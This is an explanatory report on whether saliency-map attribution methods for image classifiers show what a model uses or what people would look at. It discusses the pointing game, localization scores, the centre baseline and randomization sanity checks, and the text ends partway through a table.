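# Saliency maps and human expectation: does a map show what the model uses or what people would look at?

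## What is a saliency map, and what would make one correct?

A saliency map is a heat map that scores each part of an input by its importance to a model's output. The model is usually an image classifier, a program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "dog" or "car". The map is bright over the parts of the picture that supposedly mattered to the label and dark over the rest. An attribution method is the procedure that produces the map from a model, an input and a chosen output. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods over the past decade or so.

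Developers use saliency maps to check what a model has learned. *Believe The HiPe* (Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison, 2021) mentions a classifier that labels biopsy images as malignant, which may be relying on the shape of the cells or on a smudge on the slide. If it relies on the smudge, a map that marks the smudge is a good map, even though the classifier is bad. Yet researchers often grade attribution methods by how well their maps agree with human-marked regions, meaning the parts of an image that people have outlined, clicked or looked at as the object or the evidence for a label. No pathologist would outline the smudge, so the good map would score lower. The usual defence is that a well-trained model uses what people would use, so this problem seldom comes up. Judging that defence requires knowing what a saliency map is supposed to show.

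### Two senses of "saliency"

The term "saliency map" comes from the study of human vision. According to Itti and Koch (2001), Koch and Ullman built a 1985 model of visual attention around one, a two-dimensional map that encodes how conspicuous the stimulus is at every location. A red berry among green leaves would score high. Such a map involves no classifier or label; it predicts where a viewer's attention will go, and researchers can check the prediction by recording eye movements.

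In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used "saliency" to mean a pixel's influence on a classifier's score for a label. They ranked the pixels of a picture by this influence, using a trained convolutional network, the layered kind of image classifier that had recently come to dominate the field. The ranking doesn't take into account where people look, so a berry could be the most eye-catching thing in the photograph and have no effect on the score.

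People still confuse the two senses, partly because Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman expected the influential pixels to coincide with the object's location. They entered their maps in a public competition for locating objects, where the method had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with the winner's 29.9%. That was a respectable result for a by-product of a network trained only on image labels, and it encouraged people to treat a saliency map as a kind of object detector.

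An experiment can also measure the two senses separately. In *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (2023), participants sorted photographs of scenes into six categories, and the experimenters mapped human attention through two eye-tracking tasks and one task in which people selected regions by hand. They compared these maps with maps computed from a network. The design allows for human attention to change with the task, so "what people would look at" may have more than one answer. From here on, this report uses "saliency" only in the model sense.

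### Three ways to compute a map

Let f be the classifier and x the image, which the classifier receives as a list of numbers, three colour values for each pixel. Let f(x) be the score the classifier gives to one chosen label, before the final step that turns scores into probabilities. The saliency map S(f, x) is a grid of importance scores. It depends on the classifier, the image and the chosen label, so a photograph of a cat and a dog can have one map for "cat" and another for "dog".

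The classifier does not supply S. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the problem has as many unknowns as the input has features but only one prediction to divide among them, so it has infinitely many solutions. A 224 by 224 image, for example, has 50,176 pixels and a single score. Every attribution method therefore needs its own definition of importance. Most of the methods discussed below belong to three families.

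**The input gradient.** This is the method of Simonyan and colleagues. Suppose first that the classifier were linear, so that the score was a weighted sum of pixel values. The size of each pixel's weight would then tell how much that pixel counts. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any given image a linear approximation works, and the gradient (the rate at which the score changes as each pixel value changes) supplies the weights:

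S(f, x) at pixel p = |∂f/∂xₚ|

For a colour image, the method keeps the largest of each pixel's three values. The computation takes one backward pass through the network, so it is very fast.

However, the gradient measures the effect of tiny changes, so it can miss an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function with one input, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the method assigns the input no importance, even though changing the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Something similar can happen in a picture when the evidence for a label is so strong that changing it slightly doesn't affect the output.

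**Grad-CAM.** A convolutional network contains many filters, each of which responds to some visual pattern. The responses of filter k form a coarse grid, its feature map Aₖ, with one value Aₖ(q) for each position q. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work with the last convolutional layer, where they expect the filters to respond to things like object parts and the grid still keeps track of where those parts are. They first give each feature map a weight, the average of the gradients of the score over the grid, and then add up the weighted maps:

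wₖ = average over all positions q of ∂f/∂Aₖ(q)

S(f, x) at position q = max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ(q))

Suppose that for the label "dog" a filter for fur has weight 0.5 and a filter for grass has weight −0.2. Where the fur filter outputs 4 and the grass filter outputs 1, the map's value is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. Where there is only grass, the sum is negative, so the map shows zero.

The resulting grid is 14 by 14 for the network VGG-16, and software stretches it to the size of the image, so the map can pick out a cat but not show which stripes mattered. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues set negative values to zero to keep only the features that push the score up. They report that without this step the maps sometimes mark more than the desired class and are worse at locating it. The design of the method was therefore already based partly on how well its maps match the object's location.

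**Occlusion.** Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across the image and recorded the classifier's output at each position. As a formula:

S(f, x) at position p = f(x) − f(x with the patch at p covered)

A large positive value means that covering the patch lowers the score a lot. The method needs only the network's outputs, but it has to run the network once for every position of the square. Cooper and colleagues observe that someone also has to choose the size of the square without knowing in advance how large the important features are. The grey square also adds something new to the picture, so when the score falls, Wang and colleagues caution, it is hard to separate the loss of an important feature from the damage done by the covering.

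Other methods make other choices, which can change the explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the literature up to the end of 2024, concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions. It cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. Two analysts using different reputable methods could therefore disagree about which parts of the input mattered most to the same prediction.

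### Plausibility and faithfulness

If methods disagree, we need a standard for choosing between them. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language systems, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two standards that researchers often conflate. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what people expect or find convincing, and faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model's output depends on. (Their wording for faithfulness refers to the model's "true reasoning process", which is more than a heat map could convey.) They describe heat maps as claims about which parts of the input are more relevant to the decision than others. Whether such a claim is true, or how accurate it is, doesn't depend on what readers think of it.

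One photograph that Zeiler and Fergus used shows a pomeranian, a small fluffy dog, with a tennis ball. When their grey square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and with the ball still in view, the network's top label became "tennis ball". For most other positions of the square, the top label remained "pomeranian". The label evidently depended on the face, so a map that is bright there is faithful, and most people would also find it convincing.

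A second network might learn to rely on a tennis ball because nearly every pomeranian in its training photographs had one nearby. The ball is then a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. Given the same photograph, this network also outputs "pomeranian". A correct map of its decision would be bright on the ball, even though that would look like a malfunction, while a map that is bright on the dog's face would look sensible but be wrong. The photograph and the label are the same for both networks, so nobody could determine which map is faithful by looking at the photograph.

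A wrong map that looks sensible is more dangerous than one that looks odd, because people might at least question the odd one. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual grounds.

Faithfulness also needs a more precise definition, because "depends on" always involves a comparison. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan note that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they have in mind what would have happened without it. For an image, "without it" could mean a black picture, a grey square over one part, or a slight change in brightness. Different choices can yield different maps, each accurate about its own comparison. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan state two requirements that should hold for any comparison. If the output does not depend on a feature at all, the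 feature should get a score of zero. If the input differs from the reference input in only one feature, and the outputs differ, that feature should get a non-zero score. The plain gradient fails the second requirement, as the flat-function example showed.

A saliency map should also explain the network's output, not activity somewhere inside the network. In a photograph of a car that Zeiler and Fergus tested, the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to text on the car's body, while the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. A map of the strongest internal response would have marked the text, which would have been misleading about why the network answered as it did. A person who outlined the car would have accepted either the text or the wheel, since both are on the car.

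Selvaraju and colleagues measured both faithfulness and agreement with people. To check faithfulness, they compared saliency maps with occlusion maps over 2,510 photographs. Grad-CAM had a rank correlation of 0.254 with the occlusion maps, against 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method. For a different network, which answers questions about images, they compared Grad-CAM with maps of where people looked to answer the same questions and found a correlation of 0.136. Both Grad-CAM correlations are low, and they can't be compared with each other because they come from different tasks. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded from the occlusion result that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the other methods. But occlusion is itself an attribution method with its own assumptions, so the safer conclusion is that Grad-CAM agreed with occlusion somewhat better than the others did.

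### When a map misses the object

A saliency map is the joint product of a model and a method, so a surprising map has two possible sources. Either the model used something surprising, or the method misreported the model. With the object as the human-marked region, there are four cases:

| | Map marks the object | Map marks something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Model uses the object** | Plausible and faithful | Neither plausible nor faithful: the method misreported the model |
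| **Model uses something else** | Plausible but not faithful: the method misreported the model | Not plausible, but faithful if the map marks what the model used |

Anyone can see which column applies by laying the map over the photograph. Which row applies depends on the model, and you can't determine it from the map alone. This is true whether the map highlights the object or misses it, although a miss is more likely to make someone suspicious.

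Sundararajan and colleagues ran into the problem with a photograph of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and it marked pixels on the leaf as well as on the butterfly. They suggest that the leaf, as context, may have contributed to the prediction. That could well be so, but the map is equally compatible with a network that ignored the leaf and a method that marked it in error. They report that every empirical test they could think of could not tell a fault in the model from a fault in the method, or either from side effects of altering the image, so they started from formal requirements instead. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) calls the same obstacle the "non-identifiability" of the source of error, and adds that a heat map counts as erroneous "given our domain knowledge", that is, in the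 judgment of the person reading it.

Real cases are less clear-cut than those in the table, because a network may use the dog and the ball together, or only part of the dog. Simonyan and colleagues recognised that a map might mark only the most distinctive part of an object, so they used colour to extend the marked area over the rest of the object before reporting its location. If a network relies on the dog's face, a faithful map will cover only a small part of the area inside an outline of the whole animal.

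Finding out which row applies requires evidence about the model from outside the map. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) gets some by controlling which parts of an image can affect each score. Its test images consist of several subimages, each with its own classification head, the final part of a network that produces the score. Each head is wired so that the other subimages cannot influence it. If a map for one head marks a different subimage, the method has failed, and surprising model behaviour cannot explain the error. The test is less informative about a map that stays inside the permitted subimage, where it could still mark the wrong part.

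The alternative is to assume which row of the table a case falls in. If well-trained models use what people would use, the bottom row is almost empty. Nearly every map that misses the object is then the method's fault, and counting hits and misses is a fair way to compare methods. But if the bottom row contains many cases, the same count rewards methods for marking the dog when the network relied on the ball.

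## How is agreement with human-marked regions measured?

Localization scores measure the overlap between a saliency map and a human-marked region. The pointing game, the best-known method that counts hits and misses, checks only whether the map's highest point falls inside the region. Localization scores differ in how much of the map they take into account, and they can give very different results for the same map.

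### The pointing game

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game to compare their own attribution method with earlier ones. It works as follows:

1. Choose a category that annotators have recorded in the image, such as "dog", and compute the map for that category.
2. Find the single highest point on the map.
3. Widen the human-marked region by 15 pixels.
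4. Count a hit if the highest point falls inside the widened region of any dog in the picture, and a miss otherwise.
5. For each category, divide the hits by hits plus misses, then average the results over all categories.

Because of the averaging, a rare category counts as much as a common one. The 15-pixel margin allows for coarse maps. Class activation mapping, a competing method and the forerunner of Grad-CAM, produced maps only 7 cells across on the shorter side. Each cell covered about 32 pixels of a 224-pixel image, so the map's peak could easily land just outside a small object. The margin helps every method, though, and it helps most on small objects. It turns a square object 50 pixels wide into an 80-pixel target with more than two and a half times the area.

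Zhang and colleagues claimed only that the game compares the "spatial selectiveness" of the maps, meaning how well a map picks out the requested object in a crowded scene. A map can score a hit without covering the whole object. Because the category comes from the annotators, a map for "dog" can also score a hit on a picture in which the classifier fails to recognise a dog. This suited the researchers because they wanted maps that located objects well, and they said that their goal went beyond explaining a classifier's decision.

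Later papers drew broader conclusions from localization scores. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) argues that a reliable map should overlap with the target object, and so uses localization to assess reliability. *G-CAME* (2023), which explains object detectors, calls the pointing game a "human evaluation metric", although the people involved only drew boxes around objects and did not judge any maps. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) state that the pointing game and two related scores assume that a map explaining a label should highlight a region that overlaps with the human-drawn box for that label. Wang and colleagues are more careful, listing localization tests among the ways to check whether explanations match users' expectations and listing tests of faithfulness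 separately.

### The centre baseline

People usually photograph things by pointing the camera at them, so the middle of a picture is a good guess for where the object is. Zhang and colleagues measured how good this guess is with a centre baseline, which always points at the middle of the image and uses neither the classifier nor the image's content. They ran it on the 4,952 test photographs of PASCAL VOC07 and on 40,137 photographs from COCO, which has 80 categories and many crowded scenes. The table compares the centre baseline with some of the methods they tested on GoogleNet, one of their three networks.

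| Pointing-game accuracy (%), 2016 | VOC07, all | VOC07, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre baseline | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Input gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Class activation mapping | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| Excitation backprop | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

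Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the classifier's score among the inputs, working backwards layer by layer. Excitation backprop, the method of Zhang and colleagues, also works backwards through the network but follows only connections with positive weights. Its contrastive version subtracts, for example, a map for "not a dog" from the map for "dog".

On VOC07, the input gradient scored 79.3%, only 9.8 points above the 69.5% of a baseline that always picks the centre of the image. Layer-wise relevance propagation on an older network, CNN-S, scored 68.1%, slightly below the baseline, though on COCO the same combination beat the baseline by 32.5% to 27.7%. The low score on VOC07 doesn't prove the method wrong, because the network may have relied on something away from the object, as when a map for "sink" peaks on the faucet.

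The pointing game is trivial when one large object fills the picture, so Zhang and colleagues also reported results on a difficult subset. An image enters this subset for a given category if the category's regions together cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present. On VOC07 the centre baseline drops to 42.6%, and the best method's lead over it grows from 15.6 to 29.7 percentage points. The difficult subset therefore separates the methods better, though a blind guess at the centre is still right more than four times out of ten.

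The problem persisted with newer models. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, note that in image classification the object often lies in the middle and takes up much of the picture. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, give the same reason for using a map with a single bright spot at the centre as a baseline, though in a test that hides parts of the image rather than in the pointing game.

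### Scores that use more of the map

The pointing game uses only one point of the saliency map. *CAMERAS* (2021) suggests that the crudeness of early saliency maps influenced this choice, and calls for scores that account for finer detail. Several such scores exist. To define them, let S(p) be the map's value at pixel p, R the human-marked region, and M the set of pixels where S(p) is above a threshold t.

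**Intersection over union (IoU)** compares the areas of M and R:

IoU = (number of pixels in both M and R) / (number of pixels in M or R or both)

The score equals 1 if the map's highlighted area and the human-marked area coincide, and 0 if they don't overlap. It depends on the threshold t. Nguyen and colleagues tried thresholds in steps of 0.05 and kept the best one for each method.

**Weakly supervised localization** turns the map into a box B and checks whether B matches the box that people drew:

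hit if IoU(B, R) > 0.5; localization error = misses / (hits + misses)

The name refers to the network's training, which uses only image labels and no boxes. Simonyan and colleagues entered this kind of test in 2013. Methods for drawing the box from the map vary. Wang and colleagues describe a version that keeps the pixels above 20% of the map's maximum and draws a box around the largest connected group. Zhang and colleagues instead set the threshold to a multiple of the map's average, chose the multiple separately for each method on held-out images, and drew one box around everything above the threshold.

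**The share of saliency inside the region** needs no threshold:

share = (sum of S(p) over the pixels in R) / (sum of S(p) over all pixels)

*Score-CAM* (2019) calls this score the energy-based pointing game, Arras and colleagues call their version relevance mass accuracy, and *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) calls it attribution localization. The formula makes sense only if no value of S is negative, so researchers first have to decide what to do with negative values. *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (2026) counts only the positive values, while *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* rescales each map to run from 0 to 1.

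**The extended pointing game** is a compromise. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) adopts it on the grounds that the original game is too forgiving. Every point above the threshold now counts, as a hit if it is inside the region and as a miss if it is outside:

accuracy = (number of pixels in both M and R) / (number of pixels in M)

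### A worked example

Suppose a photograph shows a pomeranian and a tennis ball, and an attribution method produces the following 5 by 5 map for "pomeranian". The bold cells mark the box an annotator drew around the dog. The dog's face is at B2, and the ball fills the four cells in the bottom right corner.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | **9** | **3** | 0 | 0 |
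| **3** | 0 | **0** | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | **0** | **0** | 4 | 4 |
| **5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The highest value, 9, is inside the box, so the pointing game counts a hit. The centre baseline would also score a hit, because the middle cell, C3, is inside the box.

The values inside the box add up to 12 and the whole map adds up to 28, so the share is 12/28, or 0.43. A map with the same value everywhere would have a share of 0.24, because the box covers 6 of the 25 cells. A large object therefore raises this score under any saliency method.

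A threshold at 20% of the maximum is 1.8, and six cells exceed it, two on the dog and four on the ball. The extended pointing game score is therefore 2/6, or 0.33. The six cells and the box share two cells and cover ten in total, so the IoU is 0.20. The IoU falls to 0.10 with a threshold at 40% of the maximum, then rises to 0.17 at 50%.

Weakly supervised localization draws a box around the largest connected piece, which here is the ball. That box doesn't overlap the dog's box, so the result is a miss. Drawing one box around all six cells, as Zhang and colleagues do, gives an IoU of 6/16, or 0.38, which is still a miss.

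Now take a second map that is zero everywhere except for the 9 on the dog's face.

| Score | Face and ball | Face only |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | hit | hit |
| Extended pointing game | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Share of saliency inside the box | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Intersection over union | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Weakly supervised localization | miss | miss |

The pointing game gives both maps the same score. The share is much higher for the face-only map, while IoU is slightly higher for the map that also marks the ball. Arras and colleagues explain that IoU favours maps that cover the object's whole surface, although a classifier may well rely on only part of it. If a network used both the face and the ball, the map that marks both could be the faithful one, but the face-only map would still have the higher share.

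Such conflicts also occur with real maps. Contrastive excitation backprop won the pointing game in 2016, but when Zhang and colleagues used the same network to draw boxes around the main object in ImageNet photographs, it had an error rate of 57.0%, against 38.7% for the plain version and 41.6% for the input gradient. They explained that the contrastive version usually highlights only the most distinctive part of an object, whereas a good box must cover all of it. In *G-CAME*, the older method D-RISE put its highest point inside the correct box 86% of the time, but only 18.4% of its saliency was inside. The scores do not always conflict. *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* reports both the share and the average IoU, and finds that they follow the same trend.

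Figures from different papers are hard to compare even when the score has the same name. *Score-CAM* reports that more than 60% of its maps' saliency falls inside the box. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* reports 51.14% for the same method on a random sample of 1,000 ImageNet images. The six methods it compares all score between 47.76% and 52.43%, so the gap between the two papers is larger than the gap between the best and worst methods.

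### Where the human-marked regions come from

All of these formulas treat R as given, but R depends on what someone asked people to do.

| Kind of region | What people had to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bounding box | Enclose the object in a rectangle | VOC07 |
| Segmentation mask | Mark the object's outline | COCO |
| Box for a phrase | Match a description to an object | RefCOCO |
| Mouse pointing | Point at parts of the picture while viewing it | SALICON |
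| Gaze | Look at the picture, sometimes with a task | MexCulture |

Boxes are coarse because their corners usually contain background. *Score-CAM* acknowledges that masks should give a more accurate evaluation. Suppose cell C2 in the worked example is actually a patch of grass beside the dog's head. A mask would exclude it, which would lower the share from 0.43 to 0.32 and the IoU from 0.20 to 0.10 without any change to the map or the network.

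Boxes and masks, however accurate, record where the dog is, not which features identify it as a pomeranian. A person who recognised the breed by its face would still include the tail in the outline. So a high score against a box or mask doesn't show that the map agrees with the evidence people use, let alone the evidence the network uses.

Clicks and gaze come closer to showing the evidence people use, if the task is right. In the ClickMe game, for example, players mark the parts of a picture that help identify the object. For the MexCulture collection of Mexican buildings, which Ayyar and colleagues use, experimenters recorded the eye movements of people trying to identify architectural styles. Only 284 of the 20,000 images have these gaze maps, which suggests how much harder they are to collect than labels. SALICON has maps for 20,000 images, but its creators collected them with a mouse,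 assuming that pointing and gaze reflect the same perception.

Gaze has no sharp boundary, so researchers use other formulas to compare it with a saliency map. One is the correlation between the saliency map and a map of where people looked. Another is the AUC (area under the curve), which *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) explains as the share of pairs in which the map ranks a place that someone looked at above a comparison place. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. These two measures can also disagree. On SALICON, Ayyar and colleagues tested AttnLRP, a recent form of layer-wise relevance propagation for vision transformers (classifiers that process a picture as a grid of patches). Its correlation was 0.673, close to the best result of 0.676, but its AUC was 0.494, no better than chance.

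*Human versus Computer Vision*, which tests models that predict where people look, points out that people look near the middle of almost any picture, so a map can also score well here just by highlighting the centre. Its corrected score takes the comparison points from where people looked in other images, so a map gets no credit for matching this general tendency. The paper also reports how far each model beats a plain blob at the centre.

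The habit of looking at the middle of an image also makes it harder to tell how far people agree with one another. Two viewers' gaze maps will partly overlap even if the viewers were interested in different things. Boxes leave less room for disagreement because people are told to enclose the object, though they may still differ over whether to include a dog's lead. Such agreement is only about the object's extent, and gives no reason to think that two people would name the same features as evidence.

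Scoring one person's map against another's with the same formula would give a useful baseline. If two people's gaze maps correlated at 0.70, a saliency map that correlated with them at 0.67 would match them about as well as another person does. If people correlated at 0.95, the same 0.67 would be mediocre. Ayyar and colleagues compare seven attribution methods but don't score a human viewer alongside them, so their results rank the methods without showing how close any of them comes to the level of agreement between people.

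### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still regularly use localization scores. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications that proposed ways to evaluate explanations and sorted the proposals into 41 groups. The largest group, with 119 references, compares explanations with a known or annotated answer. The next largest, with 75, alters the input in the order the explanation suggests. These figures count original proposals, not how often people use them. The largest group also includes artificial datasets in which the experimenters know the right answer, so not all 119 references rely on human-marked regions. Dembinsky and colleagues list this group under both plausibility and fidelity (their word for faithfulness). Listing it under fidelity makes sense for artificial data, but for ordinary photographs it requires assuming that the network uses what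 people marked.

Some papers from 2026 apply these scores to new kinds of models. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* still uses the pointing game with the 15-pixel margin from 2016. *Bits, Not Boxes* applies a similar test to vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about pictures. Its maps are divided into cells, and a cell counts as part of the target if the human-marked region covers at least 25% of it, so a hit may land on a cell that is mostly background.

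Chen and Nordling (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Reliability of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for RhythmFormer Remote Photoplethysmography*, use a related score for a network that estimates heart rate from facial video. Their "skin coverage" measures how much of a map falls on the skin, where the colour changes that reveal the pulse occur. They treat coverage as separate from the network's accuracy, and their results support this. Within a single participant and recording condition, coverage was unrelated to the error in the estimated heart rate.

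Other researchers give localization a more prominent role. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) presents it in the abstract as the main practical result, with one new method outperforming all the baselines on a vision transformer. Localization also guided the choice of the method's settings. The settings that localized best scored 0.711, and replacing the method's treatment of one part of the network with ordinary gradients reduced this to 0.624. Choosing settings this way favours maps that stay on the object, whether or not the network relied on it.

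## Why can a map score well without showing what the model uses?

A localization score depends on the classifier f only through the saliency map S, and no step of the calculation checks S against f. The human-marked region R can't provide that check either. The boxes in VOC07, for example, are older than all the networks Zhang and colleagues tested on them, so they can't reflect what those networks learned.

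In the pomeranian example, one network relies on the dog's face and the other on the tennis ball. A method that marks the face for both networks scores two hits, even though its map of the second is wrong, while a method that maps both correctly scores one hit and one miss.

### Roads, microwaves and faucets

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier outputs "car" partly because of the road, a correct map would mark some of the road, and a test against the box around the car would lower the map's score for it. They make the same point about a classifier that detects cows by the grass. In their view, agreement with human-marked regions measures how well a map matches people's idea of what matters, but can't establish whether the map shows the true cause of the output.

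Cooper and colleagues give the example of a kitchen, where a microwave is good evidence that a fridge is nearby. A classifier may therefore get much of its confidence in "fridge" from the microwave. A faithful map would mark both appliances, but it would score worse in the pointing game if the microwave were brighter than the fridge. They add that even a classifier with 100% accuracy might not use the features that people would.

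Both examples are hypothetical, but Zhang and colleagues show a real case. Their GoogleNet map for "sink" peaked on the faucet, and their map for "skis" peaked on the ski poles. They present both as typical failures and explain that the network's attention "falsely" lands on the faucet because faucets and sinks often appear together. But if the two often appear together in the training photographs, a network could well learn to treat a faucet as evidence of a sink. In that case, the map correctly showed what the network used, and the pointing game counted it as a miss. Covering the faucet and checking whether the score for "sink" falls would help decide between these explanations.

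Elsewhere in the same paper, Zhang and colleagues interpret an unexpected map differently. They trained a classifier on about 18,000 tags from web images and computed its map for "father" in a family photograph. The map mostly marked the child. They inferred that the classifier may depend strongly on the presence of a child to identify a father. This interpretation is sensible, and a similar one would be just as sensible for the sink and the faucet.

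The pointing game also leaves out many of the predictions that developers would most want to understand, because it only uses labels that annotators recorded for the image. Petsiuk and colleagues show a photo of sheep in which a standard network, ResNet50, also detects a cow. Their map for "cow" marks the one black sheep, which suggests that the network misclassified it as a cow, perhaps because black sheep were rare in its training data. The photo has no cow to draw a box around, so the pointing game can't score this map.

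Cooper and colleagues credit the worry about the pointing game to Zeiler and Fergus, but this can't be right as worded, since their paper appeared in 2013 and the pointing game in 2016. Zeiler and Fergus did ask a related question, whether a classifier identifies the object or just uses the surrounding context. They concluded from their grey-square tests that the model was locating the objects, but they show only three test images, which is little evidence for a general conclusion. They also show a feature map in the network's top convolutional layer that responds to grass in the background, though this doesn't establish whether any label depended on the grass.

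Despite their objection, Cooper and colleagues call the pointing game "at least a reasonable proxy, given a well trained model". A simple calculation shows what must be true for them to be right.

### When does a more faithful method score higher?

The model below is a simplification devised for this discussion and doesn't come from any of the papers. It assumes that each image has one point that influences the classifier's output most, and it uses three quantities:

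- q is the share of images in which the most influential point lies inside the human-marked region.
- a is the chance that a method's map peaks at the most influential point. It serves as a crude measure of faithfulness.
- b is the chance that the map peaks inside the human-marked region when the method has not found the most influential point.

A method can score a hit by finding the influential point when it is inside the region, or by missing the influential point and landing in the region anyway. If these chances are independent, the expected pointing-game score is

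score = aq + (1 − a)b = b + a(q − b)

The second form shows how the score depends on faithfulness. If b stays the same, increasing a raises the score only when q is greater than b. When b is greater than q, a method scores lower as it becomes more faithful, because each influential point it finds is less likely to be in the region than a point it picks wrongly.

The table shows two comparisons. In the first, the unfaithful method is very good at finding objects. In the second, both methods have b = 0.28, which is about the score on COCO for always guessing the centre of the image without looking at it.

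| | q | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful method that finds objects | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Faithful method | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Less faithful method, hard images | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| More faithful method, hard images | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.88 |

In the first comparison, the method that finds the influential point in 20% of images scores higher than the method that finds it in 90%. In the second, the 90% method scores much higher.

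A well-trained model might have a higher q than 0.80, but the faithful method would score higher in the first comparison only if q were above about 0.986, where the two scores are equal (0.2q + 0.76 = 0.9q + 0.07). If the classifier relied mainly on something outside the marked region in just 2% of the images, the unfaithful method would still score higher. The usual defence of localization scores, that q is high for well-trained models, is therefore not enough, because how high q must be depends on how often the methods hit the object by other means.

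You can't work out a from the score alone either. A score of 0.79 could come from the faithful method in the table, or from a method with a = 0 that never finds the influential point but lands on the object 79% of the time.

The model's assumption that an image has a single most influential point may not hold, because an output often depends on several parts of the image together. For example, the model doesn't fit a network that needs both the face and the ball well. Which point counts as most influential also depends on what the covered or altered image is compared with. The model also describes only the pointing game. Scores such as intersection over union depend on the whole shape of the map, so they would need a different formula, although they too compare the map only with R.

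The independence assumption is the most doubtful. It requires a method to be just as good at finding the influential point outside the marked region as inside it. A method that is drawn to objects will find influential points on the dog more easily than influential points on the lawn. To allow for this, let a₁ be the chance of finding the influential point when it is inside the region and a₂ the chance when it is outside:

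score = q[a₁ + (1 − a₁)b] + (1 − q)(1 − a₂)b

As long as b is between 0 and 1, raising a₁ always raises the score, and raising a₂ always lowers it unless q is exactly 1. A method therefore loses points by becoming more faithful on the images where the model uses something unexpected, even when q is greater than b. If the faithful method from the table, with q = 0.80 and b = 0.70, lost all its ability to find influential points outside the region, a₁ would stay at 0.9 and a₂ would drop from 0.9 to 0. Its score would rise from 0.79 to 0.92, though it would now miss every smudge on a slide and every tennis ball.

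### Maps that barely change when the model does

A method could have a high b even if it takes nothing from the classifier. Favouring the centre of the picture gains some hits, as the centre baseline does, and using the picture itself can gain more. Objects usually have outlines and texture, while sky, water and walls have much less, so a map that marks visual detail will often peak on an object.

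In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps from some popular methods depend on what a network has learned. They had noticed that maps from several methods looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. In their randomization tests, they replaced what a network had learned with something random and checked whether the maps changed. If the maps don't change, they can't be explaining what the network learned.

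They ran two versions. In one, they randomized the network's weights layer by layer, starting nearest the output and working down until no learned weights remained, and compared the new map with the original after each step. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. They also randomized one layer at a time while leaving the others intact, with similar results.

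The other version shuffles the labels in the training set and trains a new network on them. Adebayo and colleagues trained this network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, but on new images it did no better than chance. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels. This experiment used small networks and simple images, such as MNIST's handwritten digits.

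The methods fell into groups:

| Method | When the weights are random | When the training labels are random |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | The map changes | The map changes |
| Grad-CAM | The map changes | The map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Integrated gradients; gradient × input | The object stays visible, but positive and negative values get scrambled | The same |
| Guided backpropagation | The map hardly changes | The map changes somewhat but still marks most of the digit |

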